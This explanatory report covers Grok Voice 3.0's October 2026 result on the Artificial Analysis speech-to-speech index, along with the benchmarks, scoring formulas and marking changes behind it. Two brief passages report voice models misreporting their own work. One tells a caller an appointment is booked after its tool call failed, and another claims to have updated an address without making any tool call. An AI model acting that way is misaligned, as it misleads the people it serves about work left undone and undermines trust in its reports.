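# Grok Voice 3.0's lead over OpenAI and Google on the Artificial Analysis speech-to-speech index

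## Speech-to-speech models and the October 2026 result

Grok Voice 3.0 is an AI model that takes in speech and answers in speech. SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company, released it on 14 October 2026, chiefly for businesses that want software to handle support and sales calls. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 86.9 out of 100 on its Speech to Speech Index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 at 83.2 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking at 82.6. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) lists all three scores. Grok held first place until 29 October, when a model from the startup Phonic passed it with 87.1.

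Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* defines the index as the unweighted average of four scores. One comes from spoken reasoning questions and another from simulated customer service calls. The other two come from live calls with paid participants, and measure how much people liked talking to the model and how often it did what they asked. The index includes only speech-to-speech models (which Artificial Analysis calls "native audio models") with valid results on all four. Many commercial voice agents work differently, so they are not ranked.

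### One phone call through two designs

The difference is easiest to see in an example call from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview*. A new patient, Joanne Mitchell, rings a clinic called Brightwater Dental. She has a member number, BD 4471 92, and wants a check-up on Tuesday at 9:30am, or otherwise on the earliest free morning. The software that answers has written instructions to act as Alex, the receptionist, along with the clinic's opening hours, a few house rules and a list of tools it may use.

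A cascaded system handles the call with a chain of separate models. A speech recogniser turns Mitchell's words into text. A language model reads that text along with its instructions and chooses the next step. To find her record, it issues a tool call, a structured request that lets a model act on another system. It calls get_account_details with her member number, and the clinic's software returns the record as text. The language model then uses check_availability to see whether Tuesday at 9:30 is free and writes a reply, which a speech generator reads aloud. Once Mitchell agrees to a time, the language model calls book_slot, which requires a slot and a name and can also take a phone number. Deepgram, a speech technology company, sells a system of this kind. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, in July 2026 it used Deepgram's own Nova-3 for recognition, OpenAI's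 GPT-4o Mini as the language model and Deepgram's Aura-2 for the voice.

A speech-to-speech model takes in the audio of Mitchell's voice and produces the audio of the answer, with no separate transcriber or voice generator. The tool calls stay the same because the booking software requires the same text fields regardless of the design. The model therefore still has to write "BD 4471 92" exactly, even though nothing else in the call has to pass through text.

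The model can change the clinic's diary only through a tool call. If its call to book_slot fails, it can still tell Mitchell in a warm voice that she is booked in for Tuesday, and she will hang up content but without an appointment. *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes conversations in which the model sounded as though it had finished the job, but the final tool call had not succeeded.

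### Delay, tone and control

Each handover in a cascaded system can add delay, because the language model needs some text before it can start and the speech generator needs some of the reply. Developers shorten the wait by passing on partial results, while a single model avoids those handovers. *Introducing the Grok Voice Agent API in partnership with xAI*, by LiveKit, which supplies software for live audio, put the response time of an early Grok voice model at under 700 milliseconds and credited the single-model design, but LiveKit was promoting a joint product. The design alone does not guarantee a fast response. Among the speech-to-speech models on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, the wait before a model starts speaking ranges from 0.04 seconds for Raon SpeechChat to 8.83 seconds for StepAudio 3 Realtime.

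In principle, the single model has its clearest advantage in handling tone. If Mitchell sighs and says "fine", a plain transcript contains only the word, so the language model cannot take the sigh into account. A model that works on the audio can, and it can also shape its own delivery. LiveKit says Grok could laugh, whisper and sigh.

The cascaded design gives the developer more control because its stages pass text to one another. An engineer can read that text, block a sentence before the caller hears it, or replace a recogniser that keeps mishearing drug names without changing the rest of the system. If a cascaded agent books the wrong day, the transcript usually shows whether the error came from speech recognition or a later decision. With a single model, the cause is harder to find, and the developer can mostly adjust only the instructions, the tools and the settings the vendor offers.

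Which design works better for callers is less clear than vendors of either suggest. Three cascaded systems appeared among the 21 entries on Artificial Analysis's first leaderboard for live calls, in August 2026. The one from ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company, came fifth for callers' preference and made the correct final tool calls in 90.5% of the calls that counted, the third-best rate on the board. Deepgram's came twelfth for preference, with 73.7%, and Inworld's came nineteenth, with 69.9%. The speech-to-speech models were just as scattered, taking both first and last place for preference. The three cascaded systems were also the vendors' standard packages, and the language models inside them were small and no longer new. A company that built its own chain around a stronger language model might do much better.

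The designs have also begun to overlap. GPT-Live-1 takes in and produces speech, and Artificial Analysis ranks it as a native audio model. In the simulated service calls, however, its voice model has instructions to hand reasoning and tool calls to a second model, either Astra or Sol.

### Full duplex, time to first audio and reasoning effort

A full duplex system can listen and speak at the same time. Suppose Mitchell reads out "BD 4471" and stops to find the rest of the number. The model should recognise that she has not finished and stay quiet. Later, when it reads the appointment back to her, it should carry on if she murmurs "mm-hmm" but stop and respond if she says "no, Wednesday". To do either, it must keep processing her speech while it talks. A model may be good at full duplex conversation but give poor answers, or the reverse.

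Time to first audio is the number of seconds a model takes to begin its spoken answer. Artificial Analysis averages it over Big Bench Audio, its set of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions. It is a rather narrow measure of responsiveness. The clock stops at the first sound, so a model that opens with "let me think about that" gets a short time however long the real answer takes. The questions also involve no tools, so the measure leaves out the time a caller like Mitchell spends waiting for the clinic's records. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the delay that suits live conversation at under half a second.

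Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Vendors call the levels names such as "minimal", "medium" and "high", and Artificial Analysis includes the level in the model's name on its charts. The setting can matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, an earlier speech-to-speech model, answered 71.8% of the Big Bench Audio questions correctly at minimal effort and 96.6% at high effort.

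Higher effort usually means a longer wait. In June 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index, GPT-Realtime-2 took 2.33 seconds to first audio at high effort and 1.12 seconds at minimal. By August the firm reported 1.14 seconds at high effort, almost the same as June's minimal-effort time. Artificial Analysis updates its speed figures to reflect how the services currently run, so a time from one month may not hold in the next.

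The October ranking therefore compares particular configurations. OpenAI's 83.2 is the score for "GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium)", the voice model backed by GPT-6 Astra at medium effort. The same voice model scored 80.1 when backed by Sol at low effort. Google's 82.6 is the score for "Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High)". News coverage tends to drop these labels. For example, *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google on speech-to-speech index* (Riley, 2026) attributes the 82.6 to "Gemini 3.8 Live", a separate entry that scored 74.5. Grok Voice 3.0 has a single entry, with no effort label.

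### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the index, began in 2023 as a side project. Micah Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant and found that nobody was independently comparing language models on quality, speed and cost together. He and George Cameron put their comparisons online in January 2024. The firm is now based in San Francisco, with Hill-Smith as chief executive and Cameron as chief product officer, and reports having tested more than 500 models. Its backers include the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the computer scientist Andrew Ng.

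The fullest account of how Artificial Analysis makes money is a podcast interview with its two founders, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). The interview is friendly, and the host, Shawn Wang, is one of the firm's backers. Hill-Smith described a staff of just over 20 and two main groups of customers. Businesses choosing AI products pay for data, reports and advice; Artificial Analysis charges $417 a month per seat for its smaller plan and negotiates the price of the larger one. Companies that build AI pay for private testing, and Artificial Analysis also offers "launch support" to the laboratories that make models. It therefore earns money from the kind of company it ranks. Hill-Smith answered that "no one pays to be on the website", and Cameron added that the public rankings have no commercial arrangement behind them.

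When a laboratory lets Artificial Analysis test a model through a private connection, that model may differ from the one customers will get. To guard against this, the firm has what its founders call a mystery shopper policy, under which it opens accounts that nobody can trace to it and repeats its quality and speed tests as an ordinary customer. Hill-Smith said that the laboratories know about the policy and have never objected, since each wants to be sure that its competitors cannot cheat. He was describing the firm's testing in general, in an interview published in January 2026, five months before the speech index existed.

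The policy addresses substitution but not a subtler problem. Hill-Smith himself said that once everyone watches a test, laboratories work to improve on it, and scores can rise faster than the models' general usefulness. He thought the only remedy was to keep building new tests.

### Company and product names

SpaceXSI has had three names in 2026, so sources from different months use different names for it. It began the year as xAI. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it in February, and *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reported its change of name to SpaceXAI five months later. On 4 October a user on X asked Musk about changing the name to SpaceXSI, and Musk replied that the company would. According to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), this followed President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".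 Musk gave no date for the change, but the new name was in use when Grok Voice 3.0 came out ten days after his reply.

The voice models' names also changed when SpaceXSI and Artificial Analysis dropped "Think Fast" from the first two numbered versions.

| Later name | Original name | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 1.0 | Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | By June 2026 |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 | 29 July 2026 |
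| Grok Voice 3.0 | The same | 14 October 2026 |

The scores confirm that the Think Fast models are the ones Artificial Analysis now lists as Grok Voice. Enterprise DNA's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 Tops the Voice AI Benchmark*, a short news item that also supplies the July date, gave Think Fast 2.0 an index score of 82.9, a time to first audio of 0.70 seconds and a price of eight cents a minute. Artificial Analysis lists the same time and price ($4.80 an hour) for Grok Voice 2.0. It now gives the model an index score of 81.3, but the formula has changed. In July the index was the average of three tests, and Grok Voice 2.0's results on those tests (97.2, 95.1 and 56.5) average 82.9. The same calculation for Grok Voice 1.0 gives 75.7, which is what Think Fast 1.0 scored when the index launched in June.

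Grok Voice Fast 1.0 and the Voice Agent API are easy to confuse with these models. Grok Voice Fast 1.0 is a separate leaderboard entry with lower scores than Grok Voice 1.0. The Voice Agent API is the service developers use to access the models, and the model behind it changes over time. Developers can fix their agent to one version or point it at the label "grok-voice-latest". Riley reports that SpaceXSI had already moved everyone on that label to version 3.0 by the day of its release, without developers having to change anything.

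## The tests behind the first index, December 2024 to July 2026

Artificial Analysis launched the index in June 2026 with three components: Big Bench Audio, Full Duplex Bench and τ-Voice. It created the first and adapted the other two from outside researchers' work. That June, the best models answered about 97% of the Big Bench Audio questions correctly, but no model in the index completed more than 53% of the τ-Voice tasks.

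### Big Bench Audio

Artificial Analysis released Big Bench Audio in December 2024 to test whether models reason worse when they have to listen and speak. According to its *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024), the firm took 1,000 questions from Big Bench Hard, a difficult written test of reasoning, and recorded them in 23 synthetic voices. It then transcribed the recordings to check that they matched the written questions, and reviewed doubtful cases by hand.

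The questions come in four types, with 250 of each. In Formal Fallacies, the model hears an argument, for example about who is friends with whom, and says whether the conclusion follows. In Navigate, it hears walking directions, such as "Take 10 steps. Turn around. Take 4 steps", and says whether they lead back to the starting point. In Object Counting, it hears a list of things, such as three blackberries, two strawberries and an apple, and gives the total. In Web of Lies, it hears a chain of claims about who is lying.

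One Web of Lies question begins with Leda, who tells the truth. Alexis says Leda lies, so Alexis is lying. Sal says Alexis lies, so Sal is truthful. Phoebe says Sal tells the truth, and Gwenn says Phoebe does, so both are truthful too. The model has to say whether Gwenn tells the truth, and the answer is yes. Each step is easy, but the model must keep track of all five people from one recording.

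The model answers aloud. In the original set-up, OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper turned the answer into text, and a judge model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared it with the official answer and marked it correct or incorrect. The judge's instructions were fairly lenient. If the model explained its working, only the final answer counted. The judge accepted "seven" for 7 and ignored misspelt names, since a recogniser can easily write "Lida" for "Leda".

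Three of the four question types have only two possible answers. A model that guessed on those and got every counting question wrong would score about 37.5%, so a score of 60% is less impressive than it looks. A few models do much worse than guessing, including Moshi, which scored 4.4%, presumably because most of its replies contained no usable answer.

In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 92% right when it read the questions and wrote its answers, but its speech-to-speech version got 66%. With written questions and spoken answers, the figure was 74%, so both listening and speaking seemed to reduce accuracy. A cascaded system built from Whisper, GPT-4o and an OpenAI speech generator was almost as accurate as text alone. At the time, Artificial Analysis recommended that design where accurate reasoning mattered most.

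A year later, the penalty had largely gone. On 17 December 2025 xAI, as SpaceXSI was then known, opened its first speech-to-speech model to developers, and xAI's *Grok Voice Agent API* (2025) claimed first place on Big Bench Audio. The technology news site Aigazine put the score at 92.3%, about what GPT-4o had scored in text and just ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio Thinking. By the spring of 2026, Aigazine had Grok in second place with 92.9%, behind a system at roughly 97%.

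#### Changes to the marking

Some of the changes in these scores come from changes in the marking. Until March 2026, Artificial Analysis left out any question that a model failed to answer. A model that answered 900 of the 1,000 questions and got 810 right would have scored 90%. From March the firm divided by all 1,000 questions, so the same model would score 81%. The firm also replaced the judge with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

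In May, Artificial Analysis changed the judge again, along with the software around it, to recognise correct answers more reliably in long replies, including those where a model talks through a wrong option before reaching the right one. Scores published before and after this change differ slightly. Aigazine reported 97.0% for Step-Audio R1.1 Realtime and 95.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its highest reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis later listed them at 97.6% and 96.6%. The new marking is the most likely cause, although a vendor can also change a model without renaming it.

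A shift of six or seven questions in 1,000 matters because the leading models are so close. At the end of November 2026, the top five Big Bench Audio scores on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard ran from 98.9% to 99.8%, a difference of nine questions. A score of 99% on a test of this length has a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way, so the order of those five models means very little. First place was worth announcing in December 2025, but a year later it was almost no help to a buyer trying to judge which leading model reasoned better.

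The test still separates weaker models and lower settings from stronger ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 96.6% at high reasoning effort and 71.3% at minimal effort, a gap similar to GPT-Realtime-2's.

### Full Duplex Bench

Full Duplex Bench mainly tests timing. It plays recorded or synthetic speech to a model and checks when the model talks, when it keeps quiet and what it does if someone speaks over it. Artificial Analysis uses four of the behaviours it tests, two from the original version and two from version 1.5.

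| Behaviour | Example at a dental clinic | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Pause handling | The caller says "I could come in on the…" and checks a diary | Stay silent until the caller goes on |
| Turn taking | The caller says "Do you have anything on Friday?" and stops | Answer promptly |
| User interruption | The model is listing prices when the caller says "Sorry, do you treat children?" | Deal with the new question |
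| Backchannel handling | The model is giving directions when the caller murmurs "alright" | Carry on with the directions |

Pause handling and turn taking need to be read together because a model that never spoke would score perfectly on pauses and zero on turn taking, while one that spoke at every silence would do the reverse. For both, the original test reports the share of recordings in which the model takes the turn. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), which used the test on a new voice model, a low figure is good for pauses and a high one for turn taking. The paper's runs included 353 pause recordings, 137 of them synthetic, and 119 turn-taking recordings. Artificial Analysis instead reports the share of correct responses, so a higher number is always better.

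The four behaviours also require different amounts of understanding. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), which adapts the test to French, points out that a model can handle a pause mainly by noticing a silence within a turn. When it is interrupted, the model has to understand the new request and drop what it was saying.

Version 1.5 sorts a model's reaction to an interruption into four groups. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) describes these as responding to the new remark, resuming what it was saying, signaling that it did not hear properly, and producing silence or something irrelevant. The test also measures how long the model takes to stop talking and to start its next response. Artificial Analysis defines the interruption score only by whether the model addressed the interruption, so a model that talks over the caller for two seconds before stopping can score as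 well as one that stops immediately.

Artificial Analysis left out several other parts of the benchmark. The original version also tests whether a model makes listener sounds, such as "mm-hmm", at suitable moments, and version 1.5 includes other people talking in the background or to the caller. A model could therefore score well even if it never made listener sounds or often responded to speech that wasn't meant for it.

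OpenAI's models were well ahead on this test in the spring of 2026. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reported that GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.1% at minimal effort and 95.3% at high effort, and that the older GPT-Realtime-1.5 and GPT Realtime Mini both scored 95.7%. Grok Voice 1.0 scored 77.8%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 74.3% at high effort, and Grok Voice Fast 1.0 scored 71.6%.

Good timing is a poor guide to whether a model can do a job. GPT Realtime Mini matched or beat much stronger models on Full Duplex Bench but completed only 15.1% of the τ-Voice tasks. Artificial Analysis removed Full Duplex Bench from the index in August 2026 but still publishes its scores.

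### How a τ-Voice call works

τ-Voice comes from Sierra, a company that sells AI customer service agents. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, took 278 tasks from an existing text benchmark and turned them into phone calls. There are 114 retail tasks, 114 telecom tasks and 50 airline tasks. The tools, company policies and correct outcomes are the same as in the text version, so the test can show how far a voice model falls short of a text model on the same work.

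In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. The model has a policy document and tools for looking up and changing orders. It must identify the customer, find the order, work out which puzzle the customer wants and make both changes. After the call, the software compares the shop's database with the one correct final state. There is no partial credit, so a model that exchanges the puzzle but doesn't correct the address fails the task. In some tasks, a language model also checks what the tested model told the customer.

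OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes the simulated customer's words, and an ElevenLabs speech generator speaks them in one of several voices. In the realistic version of the test, the software then adds street or indoor noise, sometimes muffles the sound, compresses it as a phone line would and drops about 2% of it. Every two seconds, GPT-4.1 also decides whether the customer should interrupt or murmur in agreement. The customer may also cough or say "hold on" to somebody else in the room.

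The software runs the call in slices of a fifth of a second, and both sides can speak during the same slice. Simulated time does not have to match real time, so the software can pause the call while GPT-4.1 composes a reply. This lets Sierra use a strong language model as the caller and repeat the same noise and interruptions for every model it tests.

### What Sierra's paper found

The paper tested three speech-to-speech models. In the clean condition, callers had American accents and there was no background noise or interruption. The realistic condition added all the difficulties at once. For the retail tasks, the researchers also added accents, noise and turn-taking behaviour one at a time.

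| Model | All tasks, clean | All tasks, realistic | Retail, clean | Retail with accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's first Grok voice agent | 51% | 38% | 48% | 30% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 49% | 35% | 71% | 60% |
| Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | 31% | 26% | 45% | 44% |

GPT-5, a reasoning model, passed 85% of the same tasks in text. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, passed 54%, three points more than Grok did with clean speech. For all three voice models, the gap between GPT-5's text score and their own clean-speech score was larger than the further drop with realistic speech. Part of that gap may have little to do with voice, because GPT-5 is a different model from any of the three and had no time limit on its reasoning. Tests of cascaded systems would help to separate the effect of speech from that of a weaker model, but the paper leaves them for later work.

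Accents lowered retail scores the most, by an average of ten points, compared with seven for turn-taking behaviour and four for noise. But the effect of accents varied widely between vendors. Grok lost 18 points when callers had varied accents, while Google's model lost one. Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative because the accents came from a speech generator, not recorded people. Some of the smaller effects are probably random variation, since Grok scored four points higher when the researchers added interruptions and other turn-taking behaviour.

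The three models also behaved differently on calls. OpenAI's always responded when it should, but correctly ignored only 6% of the murmurs, coughs and asides. Grok ignored 57% of them, but cut in before the caller had finished on 84% of turns. Google's model interrupted much less, but failed to respond to nearly a third of what callers said. None of these measurements count toward the pass rate. A call passes if the database is correct at the end, even if the model was rude or clumsy.

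To find out why calls failed, two people reviewed 91 failed simulations and noted the first serious error in each. One group came from tasks that text models passed but most voice models failed even with clean audio, and the other from tasks that most voice models passed until the audio became realistic. The voice model was at fault in 79% of the first group and 90% of the second. The simulated customer made the mistake in the remaining 14 calls, so the scores include a few failures that the tested model did not cause.

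The most common problem was verifying the caller's identity. Models got names and email addresses wrong even when the customer spelled them out letter by letter, and then could not open the account. Others lost track of requests with several parts. In one call, the model told the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call. Artificial Analysis later found the same kind of failure in calls with real people.

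### The caller who cannot hear

The simulated customer reads the transcript that the tested model produces alongside its speech, but never hears the speech itself. If the model quotes a fee of fifty dollars but slurs the word so that it sounds like "fifteen", the transcript still has "fifty", and the simulated customer carries on with the correct figure. A real customer might agree to the wrong price. The test also doesn't penalize stammering, odd stress or mispronounced names, as long as the transcript is right.

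When Ray and colleagues checked this, their reviewers could understand the model's speech in all 91 failed calls, so the shortcut probably made little difference to the results for those three models. Sierra's *τ-voice*, a post introducing the benchmark, says the assumption may need another look as models become more expressive. Speech can also be intelligible without sounding natural or pleasant, and neither the paper nor the post scores those qualities.

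The simulation is easier than a real call in other ways. The customer has a perfect memory and is more patient than real people, and the tools respond instantly. A model that keeps asking the customer to spell a surname may eventually get it right and pass, even if a real caller would have lost patience.

### Artificial Analysis' version and the 67.3% figure

Artificial Analysis ran all 278 tasks itself, with GPT-4.1 as the customer and ElevenLabs for the voices. The customer again reads the model's transcript. Of the seven callers, Matt Delaney, a calm man from the American Midwest, and Lisa Brenner, an impatient woman from the suburbs, speak standard English. The others are Mildred Kaplan, who is in her early eighties and needs help with technology; Wei Lin, who speaks quickly with a strong Sichuan accent; and three callers with strong Bengali, French and Maharashtrian accents. Where possible,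 Artificial Analysis averages the three most recent runs of each model, which makes its scores steadier.

In its first results, in May 2026, Grok Voice 1.0 led with 52.1%, followed by GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort with 39.8%, GPT-Realtime-1.5 with 38.8% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with 37.7%. GPT-Realtime-2 had the best airline result, at 63%, but its results in the other two industries left it behind Grok overall. A summary on a developer site, BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads with 52% Real‑World Success*, put Grok's average call at 5.6 minutes.

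A much higher score for the same Grok model had already been reported. When xAI released the model on 23 April, its *Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (2026) claimed first place on Sierra's own τ-Voice leaderboard under realistic conditions. Doolpa's *xAI Launches grok-voice-think-fast-1.0* (2026) gave the score as 67.3%. Sierra also credits the model with 67%, a 29-point jump in about two months by its account, and attributes the gain to xAI adding explicit reasoning to a speech-to-speech model.

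The difference between 67.3% and 52.1% is about 42 calls out of 278, which is too many to attribute to chance. Neither Sierra nor Artificial Analysis explains it, but a plausible cause is that the two firms gave Grok the same tasks but used different voices for the callers. Sierra keeps its official voices private so that developers cannot tune their models to them, and supplies a script that generates similar ones. Artificial Analysis made its own voices from prompts it adapted from Sierra's public code.

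Scores for other models fit this explanation. GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored slightly higher with Artificial Analysis (38.8%) than in the realistic condition of Sierra's paper (35%), so Artificial Analysis' version does not seem to be harder for every model. The first Grok voice agent scored 38% in the paper, while Grok Voice Fast 1.0, probably the same model under a later name, scored 27.4% with Artificial Analysis. Both Grok models lost more than ten points with Artificial Analysis, while OpenAI's lost none. In Sierra's own experiment, a change of accent lowered Grok's score more than any other model's.

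This is still a guess, because the two firms may have used different settings or different releases of Sierra's code, and xAI may have changed the model between the tests. Running one Grok model with both sets of voices would settle much of the question. Until then, the two percentages should not appear in the same comparison. Grok Voice 1.0 came first on both leaderboards, but a company deciding whether to let it answer the phone would care whether it fails a third of these calls or nearly half.

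### Version 1.0 of the index

Artificial Analysis combined the three tests into an index on 23 June 2026, giving each a third of the weight. The index included only models with results on all three, so it left out Step-Audio R1.1, which had the best Big Bench Audio score at the time. The table shows the total and component scores for the four leading models in June and three entries from July.

| Month and model | Big Bench Audio | Full Duplex Bench | τ-Voice | Index |
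|---|---|---|---|---|
| June: GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | 96.6 | 95.3 | 39.8 | 77.2 |
| June: Grok Voice 1.0 | 97.1 | 77.8 | 52.1 | 75.7 |
| June: GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 81.4 | 95.7 | 38.8 | 72.0 |
| June: Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) | 96.6 | 74.3 | 37.7 | 69.5 |
| July: Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 99.2 | 98.4 | 54.6 | 84.1 |
| July: Grok Voice 2.0 | 97.2 | 95.1 | 56.5 | 82.9 |
| July: GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High) | 96.0 | 95.7 | 45.7 | 79.1 |

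Grok Voice 1.0 beat GPT-Realtime-2 on two of the three tests in June but still came second on the index. Its 12.3-point lead on τ-Voice added about four points to its index score relative to OpenAI's model, but its 17.5-point deficit on Full Duplex Bench took away nearly six. Its lead on Big Bench Audio was too small to make up the difference.

Grok would have come first by a few tenths of a point if Full Duplex Bench had counted for a quarter of the index and the other two tests for three eighths each. No weighting is obviously correct. Equal thirds are simple and hard to call biased, but they give a point for continuing to speak through an "mm-hmm" the same weight as a point for completing a customer's request. A business that mainly wanted its calls resolved would have had good reason to prefer Grok in June, even though it didn't rank first.

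The same arithmetic put GPT-Realtime-1.5, OpenAI's older model, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. It scored 15 points lower than Gemini on the reasoning questions and only one point higher on the service calls, but it came third because it led by 21 points on Full Duplex Bench.

### Grok Voice 2.0 and Qwen in July

xAI brought out Grok Voice 2.0 at the end of July and fixed the weakness that had cost it first place. The model's Full Duplex Bench score rose from 77.8% to 95.1%. That alone accounts for almost six of the seven points it gained on the index. Its τ-Voice score improved by 4.4 points and its reasoning score hardly moved. xAI's *Introducing Grok Voice 2.0* says that the company used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to bring the model closer to the patterns of human conversation. As a result, xAI says, it speaks in shorter sentences and asks one question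 at a time. This may also have helped with timing, though xAI does not say which part of the training changed the score.

xAI's announcement set the new model beside its predecessor, GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Grok had the highest index score of the four. The comparison did not include Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which stood at 84.1 against Grok's 82.9.

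Some coverage nevertheless put Grok first overall, including Enterprise DNA's report that it topped "the voice AI benchmark". Basenor's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 Hits #1* was more careful, explaining that the first place Musk had publicised was for τ-Voice.

Qwen's overall lead came from the two easier tests. It led Grok by two points on Big Bench Audio, where both models were close to the maximum, and by 3.3 points on Full Duplex Bench. It trailed Grok by 1.9 points on the customer service calls, or roughly five calls in 278.

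## Human callers added to the index, August 2026

In the three tests behind the June index, the questions and interruptions were recorded and a language model wrote the customer's lines, so nobody spoke to the models live. On 24 August 2026, Artificial Analysis announced the Speech Agent Arena, in which paid participants hold live conversations with two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer. By the end of the month, results from these conversations made up half of the index.

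### One round of the Arena

In the dental booking scenario, the participant plays Joanne Mitchell. The participant has a card with Joanne's personal details, the appointment she wants, and an instruction to have the clinic read back the day and time.

The participant then makes the call twice, first to Model A and then to Model B, without knowing which company made either. Both models have the same instructions and tools, and both speak first, answering the phone as Alex. The instructions leave room for mistakes, since Alex has to confirm a new patient's registration before booking, use a tool for any fact that a tool can supply, and stay on the line until the caller has clearly finished. In Artificial Analysis's demonstration recordings of four systems, this call lasted between 2 minutes 12 seconds and 3 minutes 10 seconds, so a round takes about five minutes of talking.

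After the second call, the participant has to pick one of the two conversations, with no option for a tie. If callers can't tell two models apart, their votes should split about evenly, and the ratings will still be close. The participant also answers more detailed questions and reports any trouble with hearing or language, but these answers don't affect the vote.

Fifteen of the Arena's 35 scenarios involve tool calls, such as the dental booking or an order for two different pizzas and a side for less than $45 with delivery. In the other 20, the caller only wants information, such as a swimming pool's Sunday hours or the price of a beginners' yoga class, and the model finds the answers in its instructions. All 35 count towards preference, but only the 15 with tools can show whether a model completed a task.

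An outside company supplies the participants, whom Artificial Analysis describes as paid and screened. Artificial Analysis has published only the dental booking scenario in full. It keeps the instructions, tools and participants' cards for the other scenarios private to make it harder for laboratories to tune their models to the test.

### How votes become an Elo rating

A vote records only that one caller preferred one model to another. To get a ranking from thousands of votes, Artificial Analysis fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons. This gives each entry a rating, and the gap between two ratings sets the expected share of votes:

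Chance that a caller prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo of B − Elo of A) / 400))

A model should win 50% of the votes against an equally rated opponent, 64% against one rated 100 points lower and 76% against one rated 200 points lower. The fitting software finds the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. It can compare two models that were never paired by using opponents they share. The method assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If callers preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of ratings could reproduce that.

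The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 to every rating would change nothing. Artificial Analysis therefore fixes OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 1000 and rates the other models relative to it. The leaderboard shows a zero margin of error for GPT-Realtime-1.5 only because its rating is fixed.

The August leaderboard had 21 entries with a combined 14,370 appearances, which implies roughly 7,200 rounds. Most entries had appeared 650 to 800 times and had a margin of error of 27 to 30 points either way. Artificial Analysis publishes a model's overall result only if the model has at least 100 appearances and a margin of no more than 75 points.

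### The Arena Score and the frozen rating

The other components of the index run from 0 to 100, so an Elo rating has to be converted before it can go into the average. The converted figure is the Arena Score:

Arena Score = 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − frozen Elo) / 400))

The Arena Score uses the earlier formula with an imaginary opponent rated 800. A model with an Elo of 800 scores 50, and one with an Elo of 1000 scores 76.0 because callers should prefer it to that opponent about 76% of the time.

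The Arena Score rises more slowly at higher Elo ratings. Going from 800 to 900 Elo adds 14 points to the Arena Score, while going from 1000 to 1100 adds nine. Since the Arena Score is a quarter of the index, those gains add 3.5 and 2.2 points to the index. Around 1000 Elo, a ten-point Elo gain adds about a quarter of an index point.

The "frozen Elo" in the formula is the model's rating when it became eligible for publication. The leaderboard's Elo column keeps changing because each new vote or competitor can shift all the ratings. Without the freeze, a model's index score could change even if the model and the test had not. For example, the live rating of Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus rose from 798 to 816 between two versions of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in November. Without the freeze, that rise would have added about 0.6 points to its index score, but the score stayed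 at 69.5.

Once a rating is frozen, later votes cannot correct its error unless Artificial Analysis refits the ratings. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Flash had a margin of error of 39 points after 168 appearances, so a model with the minimum of 100 appearances would have a margin of about 50. For a model rated near 1000, that means an uncertainty of roughly 1.3 index points either way.

It is also unclear exactly when the firm froze the ratings. The leaderboard does not list the frozen ratings, but they can be calculated from the index scores and the other three components. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus has a frozen rating of about 775, although in August it was rated 699 and had already passed 100 appearances. Grok Voice 2.0 has a frozen rating of about 1009, compared with 908 in August. Nearly every other model from the August leaderboard also has a frozen rating above its August one. Artificial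 Analysis probably froze these ratings some weeks later than its rule suggests, after more votes had come in. With its August rating, Grok Voice 2.0 would have an index score of about 78.4 instead of 81.3.

### Task Success Rate

Task Success Rate measures whether the model completed a task, such as booking a clinic appointment, which the vote can't show. It uses only the 15 scenarios with tools. The rate is the share of eligible calls in which the model made the correct final tool call or calls, as judged by two language models.

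The first judge evaluates only the participant. It reads the scenario and the transcript and decides whether the person attempted the task, made a request that the second judge can assess, and gave the model a fair chance to act. A call is excluded if the person abandoned the task, refused to give a necessary detail or asked for something the card ruled out, or if the transcript is broken or incomplete. Small departures from the card don't exclude a call if the correct final tool call would be the same.

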